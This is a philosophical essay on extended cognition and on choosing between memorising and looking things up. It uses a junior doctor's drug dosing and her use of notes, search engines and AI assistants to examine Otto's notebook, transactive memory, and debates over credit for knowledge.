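# Extended Cognition and the Choice Between Memorising and Looking Up

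## What it means to leave knowledge in a tool

People leave knowledge in a tool when they rely on something outside the head, such as a notebook, a reference book, a search engine or an AI assistant, for information they would otherwise have to remember or work out. The habit is as old as writing. Philosophers argue over whether information kept this way can belong to a person in the way a memory does. Psychologists measure what people remember and forget when a tool holds the information for them. People who train and examine professionals must decide what students should still learn by heart.

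A junior doctor on a hospital ward has to prescribe an antibiotic for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms. In this invented example, the standard dose is 5 milligrams a day for each kilogram of body weight, and patients with weak kidneys need less because they clear the drug slowly. The doctor may remember the rule and work out a daily dose of 350 milligrams. She may look up the rule in the hospital's drug reference and do the same calculation. Or she may type the patient's details into an AI assistant and get back a dose with a line of explanation. The prescription could be the same each time, but what she knew, what she did, and what she could do tomorrow if the computers were down would differ considerably.

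### What the doctor carries in her head

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind and use at one moment. Without silent repetition (rehearsal), its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Psychologists measure its capacity in chunks. A chunk is whatever the person already treats as a single unit. The classic estimate was seven chunks, give or take two, but later work lowered it to four, give or take one. Long-term memory keeps information for minutes to decades, and *Working Memory Constrains Long-Term Memory in Children and Adults* describes its capacity as effectively unlimited.

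The doctor has to hold the dosing rule, the patient's weight and the kidney result in working memory while she combines them. A rule she has just read on a screen takes up room in the same limited space as one she has recalled. Her training does reduce the load, because "5 milligrams per kilogram" is probably one chunk to her, while it might be three or four to a layman.

*Bridging the Gap Between Believing and Memory Functions* describes how psychologists distinguish two kinds of long-term memory. Declarative memory covers facts, events, lists and routes, and is open to conscious awareness, while procedural memory shows only in performance. Philosophers draw a similar line between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. The doctor knows that the dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram and also knows how to put a needle into a vein. A book can hold the dose without loss,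 but it can only describe the needle technique, and nobody acquires the skill just by owning or reading the description.

Almost everything the doctor knows at any given moment is dispositional belief, which a person holds without currently thinking of it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), give the example of Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga believed this before she consulted her memory, where the belief was "sitting somewhere in memory, waiting to be accessed". In the same way, the doctor believes the dosing rule on her day off, and while asleep. Such a belief looks a little like an entry on file, and Clark and Chalmers use this likeness to argue for extended cognition, the thesis that objects outside the body can be literal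 parts of a person's thinking.

A doctor may not know a dose but know which reference has it and under what heading. She has access knowledge, which means she knows where and how to find the information. Samuel Johnson, the English critic and dictionary-maker, drew this distinction in April 1775, when his host found it odd that he had gone straight to the shelves to study the backs of the books. "Knowledge is of two kinds", Johnson replied. A person may know the subject, or may "know where we can find information upon it". The quotation usually ends there, but Johnson added that anyone looking into a subject must first learn which books cover it, and needs catalogues and the backs of books to do so. Finding things out therefore takes knowledge too, which somebody has to acquire.

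### Handing work to objects and to people

Opening the drug reference is a case of cognitive offloading. In *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Risko and Gilbert (2016) define this as physical action that changes how much information a person has to process for a task, in order to reduce the mental work. Their definition is broad enough to include both programming a phone with a reminder and tilting the head to look at a rotated picture, which spares a person from rotating it in imagination. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (Richmond and Taylor, 2025) uses a narrower definition that covers only the load on memory, with the shopping list as its standard example.

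Neither definition implies that offloading is good or bad. Offloading makes the task at hand easier, but whether it leaves the person better or worse off is a separate question that requires evidence. *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper on repeated questioning of AI systems, counts notes, reminders, calculators and web searches as offloading that can support thought, and identifies the problem as handing over tasks that are necessary for learning, judgment or synthesis. The definitions also leave open whether the tool is part of the person's mind. Philosophers who disagree about whether the drug reference is part of the doctor's mind can still agree that she has offloaded the dose.

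People also offload knowledge onto each other. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed in 1985 that couples and groups have a transactive memory, a shared memory in which each person remembers who holds which information. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, illustrate it with a blackout in which one partner doesn't know where the candles are but can find them by asking the other. They compare the arrangement to separate computers that share their storage because each keeps a brief directory of what the others contain. Strangers base their directories of each other mostly on stereotypes. Couples improve theirs by agreeing who is responsible for what (whoever takes on the bills becomes the household's source on money), by noticing which of them is better at what, and by keeping track of who heard a piece of news first or most recently.

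To test the idea, Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 student couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people stayed with their partner, and the rest worked with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences, such as "Yeasts reproduce by budding", from seven categories including science, food and television. They knew that the test would score them as a pair. The experimenters told half of the pairs which partner should remember which categories and gave the others no such instructions. After five minutes with a jigsaw puzzle, each person worked alone to write down the underlined words they could recall from the sentences. A word counted for the pair if either member had it.

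| | No categories assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Real couples | 31.40 words | 23.75 words |
| Pairs of strangers | 27.64 words | 30.14 words |

Wegner and colleagues call the couples' lead in the unassigned condition not particularly robust, and it reaches the usual threshold for significance only because they used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The reversal in the assigned condition is much firmer and more interesting for the theory. Imposing a division of labour lowered real couples' scores by about a quarter but did not lower strangers' scores. Wegner and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that couples already had a silent arrangement about who remembers what, and that an imposed one would interfere with it, as each partner sometimes followed the new plan and sometimes slipped back into the old one. The experiment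 did not observe that slippage directly, but the explanation fits with the couples' answers about which partner was the expert. They agreed on 5.52 of the seven categories, where guessing would have given 3.5.

Researchers soon took the theory beyond couples. In a review of that work, Lewis and Herndon (2011) list studies of laboratory groups, product development teams and global sales teams. Wegner argued in a 1995 paper that such a group has to learn who knows what, send new information to the right member, and plan its searches accordingly. On a hospital ward, for example, the doctor knows that the pharmacist knows about doses in kidney disease, notices about new drugs go to the pharmacist, and the doctor rings the pharmacy first when a hard case comes in.

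Wegner came to think that a tool could be a member of such a group, and that the internet had become one. He based this partly on memory experiments that other researchers have since had trouble repeating. "You just have to remember who knows it", he told Harvard Magazine in *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*. The analogy holds up to a point. Human partners each keep a directory of what the other knows, and each can tell the other when something changes. With the doctor and her drug reference, only the doctor has a directory. She knows roughly what the book contains, but if the publisher drops an entry, she learns of it when she goes to look.

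### Storing, finding and reasoning

The term "offloading" is so broad that it can hide which work the doctor has handed over. Arriving at a dose takes three kinds of work: something has to store the rule, someone has to find it when the patient is there, and someone has to reason with it. Here, reasoning means seeing that the rule calls for 5 times 70 and then judging whether this patient's kidneys can take the full amount.

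A printed reference book stores the information, but the doctor must still know that the book exists, what the drug is called, and that there is a separate table for kidney disease. The index helps a little with finding, so the line between storing and finding isn't sharp. A search engine both stores and finds information. She types the drug's name and the word "dose", picks a result that looks trustworthy, reads it, and applies it to the patient herself. With an AI assistant, she can hand over the reasoning as well. She describes the patient, and the assistant gives a dose in milligrams for that person, having already applied the rule, done the arithmetic and adjusted for kidney disease.

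Several recent papers distinguish generative AI from earlier tools in about the same way. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, write that people used search engines mainly to store information, whereas generative AI (systems that compose text or other material in response to a request) also selects, evaluates and synthesises it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, write that earlier tools took over storage and calculation and left the composition of thought to the user. A pocket calculator that multiplies 5 by 70 is surely doing some of the reasoning, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on students' mathematics, reasonably argues that it performs a narrow, well-defined step while its user keeps hold of the structure of the problem. A doctor using a calculator still has to know that the problem calls for multiplication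 and which numbers to multiply.

*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) divides the work into a longer list of operations, including retrieval, comparison, calculation, summarising and revision, and considers who carries out each one. For a drug dose, it is enough to distinguish storing, finding and reasoning.

Search engines and AI assistants are no longer clearly separate products. Mittal and colleagues wanted to compare people who learned about nutrition through ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, with people who learned through Google Search. Google had begun to put an AI-written summary above its results, so the researchers had the Google group add "-ai" to every query to remove it, and checked screenshots to confirm they had. A doctor who doesn't add "-ai" may get finished reasoning at the top of the page when she thinks she is only searching.

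She can also ask an AI assistant for only the standard rule, then do the arithmetic and think about the kidneys herself, using the assistant as a quick reference book. The tool's abilities limit how much she can hand over, but she decides how much she does. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses the researchers Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for the extreme case, in which a person adopts an AI system's output as their own answer with minimal scrutiny. That person gives up control of the problem, while the calculator's user gave up only one step of it.

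### An old complaint

People have worried about leaving knowledge in tools since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*, quoted here in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation. Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented arithmetic, astronomy, dice and, most important of all, letters. Theuth recommends writing to the king, Thamus, as "an elixir of memory and wisdom" that will improve the Egyptians' memories. Thamus replies that Theuth is too fond of his invention to judge it, and that writing will weaken memory because people who rely on "external characters which are no part of themselves" will stop practising their memory. He calls writing "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding", and says its users will read a great deal without instruction and seem to know many things of which they are mostly ignorant.

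Socrates then adds his own complaint that written words are like figures in a painting, which look alive but, when questioned, stay silent or repeat the same words. This complaint still has some force against a drug reference, but much less against an AI assistant, which will respond to follow-up questions at any length. The point about seeming to know is, if anything, stronger for an AI assistant, since *Doom Researching* observes that generative AI turns information into fluent language that resembles the user's own reasoning.

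Margondai and colleagues rightly remark that literacy is "not generally thought to have diminished human cognition". That does not refute Thamus's prediction in Plato's story, which was a narrower one about memory. People who can write things down may well practise their memory less and still think better on the whole, because they have much more to think with.

His speech also runs together two questions that need separate answers. The first, a question for philosophy, is whether knowledge kept in a tool can be a person's own. Thamus takes a side on it when he calls written characters "no part of" the people who use them. The second, for anyone who studies, teaches or practises a profession, is what people should still learn by heart. When he complains that people will leave their memory unpractised, he assumes that there are things they ought to keep in their heads. Someone could reject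 his view on the first question and still accept that assumption. Perhaps the drug reference in the doctor's pocket really is part of what she knows, but she might still be wise to memorise the doses she will need in an emergency, when there is no time to take it out.

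## The argument that thinking extends into tools

Clark and Chalmers think Thamus was wrong, at least for some writing and some people, to say that written characters are no part of the people who use them. They first argue that some of the work that counts as thinking happens outside the body. They then make the bolder claim that a person can count as believing something because of what is written in a notebook. One can accept the first claim and still reject the second.

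### Turning shapes in Tetris

In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall from the top of the screen and the player has to fit them into a wall at the bottom. To see whether a shape will fit, a player can turn it in her imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite the researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to move it into position. They call such a press an epistemic action, because it changes the world to make a mental task easier. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam is a pragmatic action, because the physical change is itself the goal.

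The next case is a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes exactly as fast as the button does. The implant's work looks like part of her thinking. Yet by hypothesis the implant does the same computation as the button, and only the location differs. Anyone who says that location decides whether the computation counts as thinking has assumed the answer. In *Memento's Revenge*, his later reply to critics, Clark adds a Martian whose brain naturally has the fast-rotating machinery, in case people object that the implant is artificial.

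Under the parity principle, which generalises from the example, an outside process counts as cognitive if we would call it cognitive were it done in the head. Wheeler points out in *Breaking the Waves* that readers often apply the principle backwards. They compare the outside process with what human brains do, find a difference, and conclude that the principle has failed. The right procedure is to start with the outside process, imagine it taking place in a head with its workings unchanged, and then decide whether to call it cognitive.

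One objection is that a Tetris player leaves the button behind when she goes home, but takes her imagination with her. Perhaps real thinking consists only of what a person can take anywhere. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this, but they reply that the worry is really about reliability. Engineers once wore slide rules on their belts wherever they went, and brains can lose abilities through injury or, temporarily, through sleep and drink. They argue that a resource is connected closely enough to its owner if it is generally there when she needs it. The reply is good, but it does little to support the Tetris example, because the button works only at the console, so they need an example of something a person always has at hand.

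### Otto's notebook

Inga, who remembered that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, has a counterpart called Otto. He has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, consults the notebook, finds the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers compare the two, and their reasoning comes down to five steps:

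1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory.
2. Her stored information counts as a belief because of the way it guides her reasoning and action.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook guides his reasoning and action in the same way.
4. Being inside or outside the skin makes no difference in itself.
5. Therefore Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

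The claim about guidance is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. To show the notebook's role, Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. If beliefs explain where people walk, the twins have different beliefs even though their brains match.

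Clark calls the reply he hears most often the "Otto 2-step". According to this reply, Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and he forms a belief about the street after looking. Clark answers that one could also say Inga first believes that her memory holds the address, then consults it and forms a belief about the street. Nobody describes her that way because the extra step explains nothing, and Otto uses his notebook just as unthinkingly. How convincing this answer is depends on how unthinking his use really is. Many ordinary note-keepers think "I wrote that down somewhere" and hunt for the page, which fits the two-step description rather well.

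Other differences between Otto and Inga seem smaller. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga's memory is also unavailable while she is asleep. Otto also has to see the page, while Inga remembers without seeing anything. Clark and Chalmers answer this second point with the Terminator of the film, whose memories appear as a display in his visual field and, they take it, are still memories.

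Four features of Otto's case persuade them that the entry is a belief:

- **Regular use.** He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- **Easy access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic acceptance.** He believes what he reads there as soon as he reads it.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

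Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past. A person might pick up an ordinary belief through subliminal perception, or because somebody tampered with her memory, without ever consciously accepting it. If beliefs in the head can arise that way, it seems arbitrary to require past endorsement for beliefs on paper. Clark later worked with the other three conditions, which philosophers now call the trust-and-glue criteria.

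Clark and Chalmers recommend using the word "believe" broadly enough that Otto counts as believing what is written in his notebook. They don't claim to describe ordinary usage, but argue that the wider notion would be more useful in explanation. A critic can object that the notebook only interacts with Otto's mind and is not part of it, or that the wider notion explains nothing new.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

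In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Adams and Aizawa object to extended cognition on the grounds that a tool can be coupled to a mind, meaning that the two interact closely, without being part of it. Nerve cells, for example, make muscles contract without being parts of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa call the inference from "coupled to" to "part of" the coupling-constitution fallacy, and they illustrate it with a joke: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They say the same inference would make a rock part of somebody's memory if he always carried it, often used it and implicitly trusted it.

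Clark replies directly in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, where he attributes much of this dispute to misunderstanding. In *Memento's Revenge*, he holds that a notebook by itself thinks no more than a single neuron does, and that the question is whether it belongs to a larger system that thinks. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends extended cognition against the charge. Anyone who argues from close connection alone does commit the fallacy, but the argument about Otto also relies on what the notebook entry does for him. It stores an address he can retrieve, which a rock would not do even if he were attached to it.

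But someone still has to say which jobs make a thing part of a mind. Adams and Aizawa demand a "mark of the cognitive", a test that separates cognitive processes from all others, and they propose one with two parts. First, a cognitive process must involve non-derived content, which means that something in it has a meaning that doesn't depend on social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook refers to 53rd Street only because English speakers have agreed on what such marks mean, whereas they think a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. Second, the process must be of the right causal kind, and they think the evidence shows that such processes happen only in brains.

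Clark tests the demand for non-derived content with Euler circles, the overlapping circles that stand for sets with members in common. Their meaning is conventional, yet picturing them is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention fixes the meaning of circles on paper, while the mental image may get its meaning in some other way. Nobody could picture a car before someone invented cars, but that doesn't make the meaning of the mental picture a matter of convention. They add that they never required every part of a cognitive process to have non-derived content. That qualification seems to help Clark, because if some parts can do without such content, the notebook might be one of them, provided the rest of Otto supplies the thoughts.

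The demand about causal kind is harder to meet. Human memory shows lawlike patterns, such as better recall for the beginning and end of a list, and Adams and Aizawa see no chance of finding laws that also cover photo albums, tattoos and notepads. Clark replies that nobody can rule out such laws without empirical research, and that processes within the brain may turn out to be just as varied. Part of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is now out of date. They contrasted the brain, which can handle language, recognise faces and drive a car, with the DVD players, computers and mobile phones of their day, which they said could not. Software now handles language very well, so they can no longer cite its inability to do so as the sign that it differs from the brain, though they could still argue that it works on different principles.

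Clark relies on common sense, our rough grasp of what thinking does in guiding intelligent behaviour, in place of a mark of the cognitive. Wheeler, who is not opposed to extended cognition, doubts that common sense supports Clark. If creationists stole the notebook in which Darwin sketched his tree of life, people would be outraged or delighted, but hardly anyone would think that the thieves had taken part of Darwin's mind. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, describes the resulting difficulty for arguments from parity, which either count far too much as part of the mind or get stuck on how finely to compare what the inside and outside parts do. Otto's notebook does what Inga's memory does if both are described loosely, as "storing information that guides action", but plainly not if they are described in the detail that a psychologist would want.

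### A cheaper explanation

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues for embedded cognition, the rival thesis that thinking depends heavily on outside objects but takes place only inside the person. He imagines a man alone in a room with his best friend. The man does not need a detailed mental picture of the room to turn and speak to her. He knows that she is the only other living thing in it, so he can find her with a quick glance for movement. The layout of the room saves him a good deal of mental work, but we need not call the room part of his mind.

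Rupert argues that the same goes for the notebook. If both theories account for the facts, we should keep the one that overturns less of what we already believe. He also argues that the notebook is not part of Otto just because we need to know about it to understand him. A historian has to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

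Rupert also objects to the trust-and-glue criteria. Suppose Otto rings directory enquiries whenever he wants a number, gets through easily, and accepts whatever the operator tells him. By these criteria, he already believes the right number for every person in the directory, which is absurd. Requiring that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past would remove the absurdity, since he has never consciously considered most of those numbers. But conscious endorsement happens inside Otto, so a theory that requires it gives the inside of the person a special status, and it becomes natural to say that Otto uses the notebook as a tool. Rupert grants that this does not refute extended cognition, because a defender can accept the special status and still hold that some parts of a belief lie outside the person.

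Rupert's other evidence comes from memory experiments. In one design, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then announces that everyone has divorced and remarried, and John is now with Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly than the old ones because the old ones interfere, an effect called negative transfer. Someone who writes down both lists doesn't have this problem. In another experiment, by Bobrow and Bower, people who made up their own sentences to link pairs such as "cow" and "ball" remembered the pairs better than people who read ready-made sentences. In a notebook, the pair is equally easy to read whoever wrote the sentence. One could define memory as any sort of access to information, which would include notebooks, but he thinks a category that broad would explain little.

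Clark accepts these differences but denies that they matter. Unlike notebook entries, memories in the brain shift and merge even when nobody is using them. An experimenter can lead a witness to misremember the colour of a car, but can't change what she wrote down by the same method. Whether she relies on her memory or her notes, the witness will use the colour she retrieves to answer questions and draw conclusions. People also learn texts by rote, sometimes in languages they don't understand, and nobody denies that this unusual kind of memory is part of the mind.

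Rupert and Clark want to use the word "belief" for different purposes. Rupert wants a category that will support laws of learning and forgetting, and the experiments give him a strong case. Clark wants to explain why Otto walked to 53rd Street, which hardly depends on whether notebooks show negative transfer. Embedded cognition can explain the walk too, with the minor addition of one belief about the notebook.

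### Tools that are useful because they differ from brains

In *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, Sutton bases a second argument for extended cognition on complementarity, the idea that internal and external parts do different things and achieve more together. This argument doesn't require notebooks to resemble brains. Written records are useful to people with brains like ours because they stay separate and fixed, whereas memories in the brain blend, interfere with one another and change with use. On this view, Otto's notebook is a rather special case because it directly replaces a failing memory.

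Sutton's best example comes from Evelyn Tribble's study of acting companies in Shakespeare's London. Between 1594 and 1597 the leading actor Edward Alleyn had to master about 71 roles, of which 52 or 53 were new. The actors didn't have the full text of the plays. Each had a script with only minimal cues, and a large sheet called a "plot", probably hung on a wall, listed mainly the entrances. Tribble argues that these documents, which looked hopelessly incomplete to modern scholars, worked because they were so sparse. An actor needed only enough information to get to the right place at the right moment. The stage, the verse and the other players prompted the rest, so no single person or document had to contain the whole performance.

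Richard Menary's version, which Wheeler describes, emphasises skill more. People learn to manipulate external symbols according to rules, and this learning changes what they can do. For example, a child who has learned where to write each digit in long multiplication can solve problems on paper that she could not solve in her head. The rules for moving the digits are themselves rules of correct arithmetic.

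Complementarity also draws attention to things the parity principle leaves out. Sutton observes that some people memorise the train timetable while others just turn up at the station, and that such differences in how much people leave in the world rather than memorise deserve study, as do differences between tools. But complementarity is a weaker argument for extended cognition than parity, and Wheeler thinks no good argument for the thesis rests on it. Cognitive scientists have mostly assumed that the machinery of the mind is in the head, and have had a good deal of success on that assumption. If the outside parts work quite differently from the inside ones, it is at least as natural to call them props for thinking as parts of it. Tribble's account of how the actors used their documents is compatible with either description.

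### A notes file, a search engine and an AI assistant

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail their criteria for being part of a person's mind "on multiple counts", unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. They thought certain files on a person's own computer might meet the criteria. Clark later said that a book in his home library would not count. Nor would access to Google on a mobile phone, because people don't automatically accept what they find there. Heavy reliance on computers is no longer unusual, so the criteria are worth applying again.

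Suppose the junior doctor keeps a file of doses on her phone, each of which she has checked and typed in herself, and also has a search engine and an AI assistant. She could use any of the three regularly enough to meet this criterion, which depends on whether she looks before she answers. If she often says "I don't know" without opening the file, its entries count less clearly as her beliefs. A doctor who consults her AI assistant about every prescription meets the criterion as fully as Otto does.

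Easy access also depends on her habits and, for the search engine and the assistant, on a working connection. The search engine provides less easy access than it seems to, because she has to choose among the results, which Otto doesn't have to do with his notebook.

The tools differ more on automatic acceptance. Clark requires the user to treat retrieved information as "about as trustworthy as something retrieved clearly from biological memory", and he contrasts this with the opinions of other people, which we usually examine. The doctor can reasonably treat her own file that way, but not a page of search results. The assistant comes closest to meeting the criterion when the doctor accepts its answers with hardly any checking.

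The search engine and the assistant fail the condition of past endorsement. She put each dose in her file because she had accepted it, but she has never seen most of the pages that a search engine can reach. Without this condition, she would count as believing their contents, and Rupert's directory problem would return on a much larger scale. The assistant also differs from Otto's notebook, where the address was on the page before he looked and so resembled a dispositional belief. The assistant composes its answer when she asks, and the answer may vary with how she words the question. Until then, there may be no entry for her belief to consist in. An assistant that only retrieved passages from her own file would be a better candidate, but mostly because of the file.

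The assistant looks stronger as a case of extended processing. If the doctor worked out in her head how much to reduce a dose for weak kidneys, everyone would call it thinking. By the parity principle, the same work is part of her thinking when the assistant does it. But a pharmacist who works out the dose over the telephone seems to qualify on the same grounds. Clark and Chalmers accept that other people can be part of someone's mind, at least where there is a high degree of trust and reliance. They suggest that one partner in a very close couple might hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. In the pharmacist's case, though, most people would sooner say that the doctor had asked a colleague.

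Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, places generative AI tools in a long history. He writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that readily take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. His claim about how people think with tools could be true even if no assistant's answer ever counted as its user's belief. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes "midtended" cognition as a new category for generative AI and considers its possible risks, including creative atrophy and alienation.

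### Trusting a tool and checking it

If automatic acceptance makes a tool part of the mind, then a tool that its user checks carefully seems to fall outside it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised an early form of this problem. Other people can reach our notebooks and diaries, and they sometimes lie or tamper, so we have reason to check what we find there, whereas we don't need to check signals within the brain this way. Clark replies that people don't check everything they perceive either. Viewers of a film clip, for example, often miss large changes to a scene while their attention is elsewhere. He suggests that where people do rely on the world unguardedly, the mind may still extend into it. He may be right, but such reliance also leaves people open to deception.

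Schwengerer (2020), in *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind*, presents the problem as a dilemma. Gotto, a museum worker with a poor memory, talks to visitors about history. He looks up events on his phone, takes what he needs from the first websites that Google lists, and repeats it without question. He satisfies the trust-and-glue criteria, but he is a careless inquirer, since website owners work hard to push their pages up the rankings and the top result may be wrong. Gotto's careful counterpart, Sgotto, compares several results and decides which source to believe. But Sgotto no longer accepts information automatically, so he cannot claim that his mind extends to the web.

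One might object that parity should excuse Gotto, since nobody demands such vigilance about ordinary memories. Schwengerer answers that writing a false restaurant address in Otto's notebook takes seconds, while planting a false belief in somebody's brain is hard, and a sensible person checks more where tampering is easier. His solution is to drop the idea that a tool is either in the mind or not. He borrows a scheme from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, in which a tool's integration with a person is a matter of degree and depends on several dimensions, including how regularly the person uses it, how much they trust it, how effortless it is to use and how well it suits them. Sgotto's phone scores low on trust and effortlessness but high on regular use, so it can still be integrated with his thinking to a fair degree.

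Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, doubt that high scores on other criteria can make up for low trust. Personalised search results suit the user better but may also give him a biased selection, and text that is easy to take in tends to seem truer than it is. They conclude that, in some cases, the properties that make a tool suitable to become part of the mind also put its user's knowledge at risk. An AI assistant that writes fluently and adapts to its user would seem to have both properties.

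Smart and Clowes's solution is for a person to check a tool first, learn what it is reliable for, and then accept its answers without further thought, much as people do with friends who have proved trustworthy. They distinguish using Google to answer a question from using it to find web pages, which the searcher must then judge. In a small trial, they put ten history questions to three systems. Google gave ten correct answers, Microsoft's Bing gave nine clear answers and Apple's Siri gave six. The remaining responses were unclear, but not necessarily wrong. Around 2016, the philosopher Michael Lynch asked Google what happened to the dinosaurs and received a creationist text. When Smart and Clowes asked the same question in October 2020, Google answered that the dinosaurs went extinct 65.5 million years ago.

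The solution works well for the doctor's file, because she checks each dose once and it doesn't change afterwards. It works less well for a service that changes after she has tested it. The dinosaur answer improved, but a dose could become wrong without her noticing, and Smart and Clowes allow that unsteady reliability would be a reason for caution. A good record on historical trivia is also weak evidence of accuracy on rare drugs. To be justified in no longer checking, the doctor would have to test the assistant on the kinds of case she meets, and for that she needs either a reference she already trusts or some doses she has memorised.

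## Knowing a fact and knowing how to find it

Suppose the junior doctor looks up the dose of a rare drug whenever a patient needs it, and has always forgotten it a week later. She does remember that the dose is in the file on her phone, under the drug's name. When no patient needs the drug and the phone is in her pocket, does she know the dose, or only how to find it?

Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, asks this about anyone who remembers where to find some facts but not the facts themselves. He takes the question from the disputed memory experiments that Wegner drew on, but suggests that the habit is familiar enough without them. He asks only about the time before the answer is on the screen. Once the doctor is reading the dose, it is also in her head, at least briefly, which would complicate the question.

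### Before the answer appears

If the phone is part of the doctor's mind, she knows the dose, because her memory includes the phone that holds the entry, along with the brain processes that prompt her to look and the finger movements that open the right file. Defenders of embedded cognition hold that her thinking depends on the phone but takes place only in her head. If they are right, she knows only how to find the dose, meaning that she can find the entry and accept it when she sees it. She doesn't know the dose itself, because knowing something requires believing it, and she has no belief about the amount when nothing in her brain specifies it.

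She isn't aware of the dose stored in her phone, but Wheeler argues that this can't count against her knowing it unless lack of awareness also counts against memory, since she isn't aware of the dispositional beliefs in her brain either.

Wheeler says here that each theory gives its own answer, but not which theory is right. Still, anyone who is sure that the doctor doesn't know the dose has a reason to reject extended cognition. *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge* (2014) makes this argument about people who rely on the mobile internet. If extended cognition is true, it argues, they have millions of standing beliefs, on such matters as the birth dates of Moroccan politicians. This is Rupert's directory problem again, and the article holds that the criteria meant to exclude such beliefs are flawed. It is harder to be sure that the doctor doesn't know what is in her file, because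 she chose every entry in it.

What a person knows also affects what others can blame her for. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology* (2018), a review of the collection that contains Wheeler's chapter, describes a discussion of this by Carter, Clark and Palermos. Someone who doesn't know how to resuscitate a stranger has an excuse for not trying. If her phone's search engine is part of what she knows, she seems to lose that excuse. Resuscitation is a skill, so a dose makes a better example. If the doctor prescribes the wrong amount without opening her file, her colleagues will blame her because she could and should have looked, and they needn't first decide whether she knew the right amount.

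### Deserving credit for being right

A doctor who correctly guesses that the dose is 350 milligrams has a true belief but doesn't know the dose. Many philosophers explain the difference with a credit condition on knowledge. As John Greco, quoted by Wheeler, puts it, when we say that people know something, "we credit them for getting it right". On the standard version, a person knows something only if she deserves credit for her true belief, and she deserves that credit if and only if she is right through the correct use of her own cognitive abilities. Pritchard (2018), in *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, thinks knowledge also requires a condition that rules out certain kinds of luck.

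Philosophers who accept the credit condition have usually placed a person's own abilities inside the head. In *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard says they have mostly assumed this without arguing for it. A student who has mastered a calculator gets her sums right because of what she can do with it, and Pritchard sees no reason to give her less credit for that than for doing a sum in her head.

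Aizawa, one of the two philosophers who raised the coupling-constitution objection, tests the idea with a hypothetical student called Otis. Otis skips his organic chemistry classes, copies the textbook onto note cards, smuggles them into the exam and scores 92. Opie, who attended and studied, also scores 92. When the tutor accuses Otis of cheating, he cites Clark and Chalmers and argues that his cards met the trust-and-glue criteria, so he already believed the chemistry on them before the exam. The tutor fails him because his performance didn't involve "the cognitive capacities that were the whole point of the test". Otis deserves some credit for making good cards, but none for knowing chemistry. Aizawa concludes that a person can meet the trust-and-glue criteria and still lack the knowledge.

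Wheeler doubts that Otis meets the criteria. Otto has relied on his notebook for a long time, whereas Otis made his cards for one exam. If Otis had used them every day until they became an ordinary part of his thinking, a defender of extended cognition could support his appeal by arguing that he knew the chemistry before the exam and retrieved it with his own memory, part of which was on cards. Wheeler calls the case inconclusive, and I agree that it doesn't settle whether Otis knew the chemistry. But the tutor could fail him even if the cards were part of his mind, because she set the exam to find out what students could do without notes, and he secretly used them.

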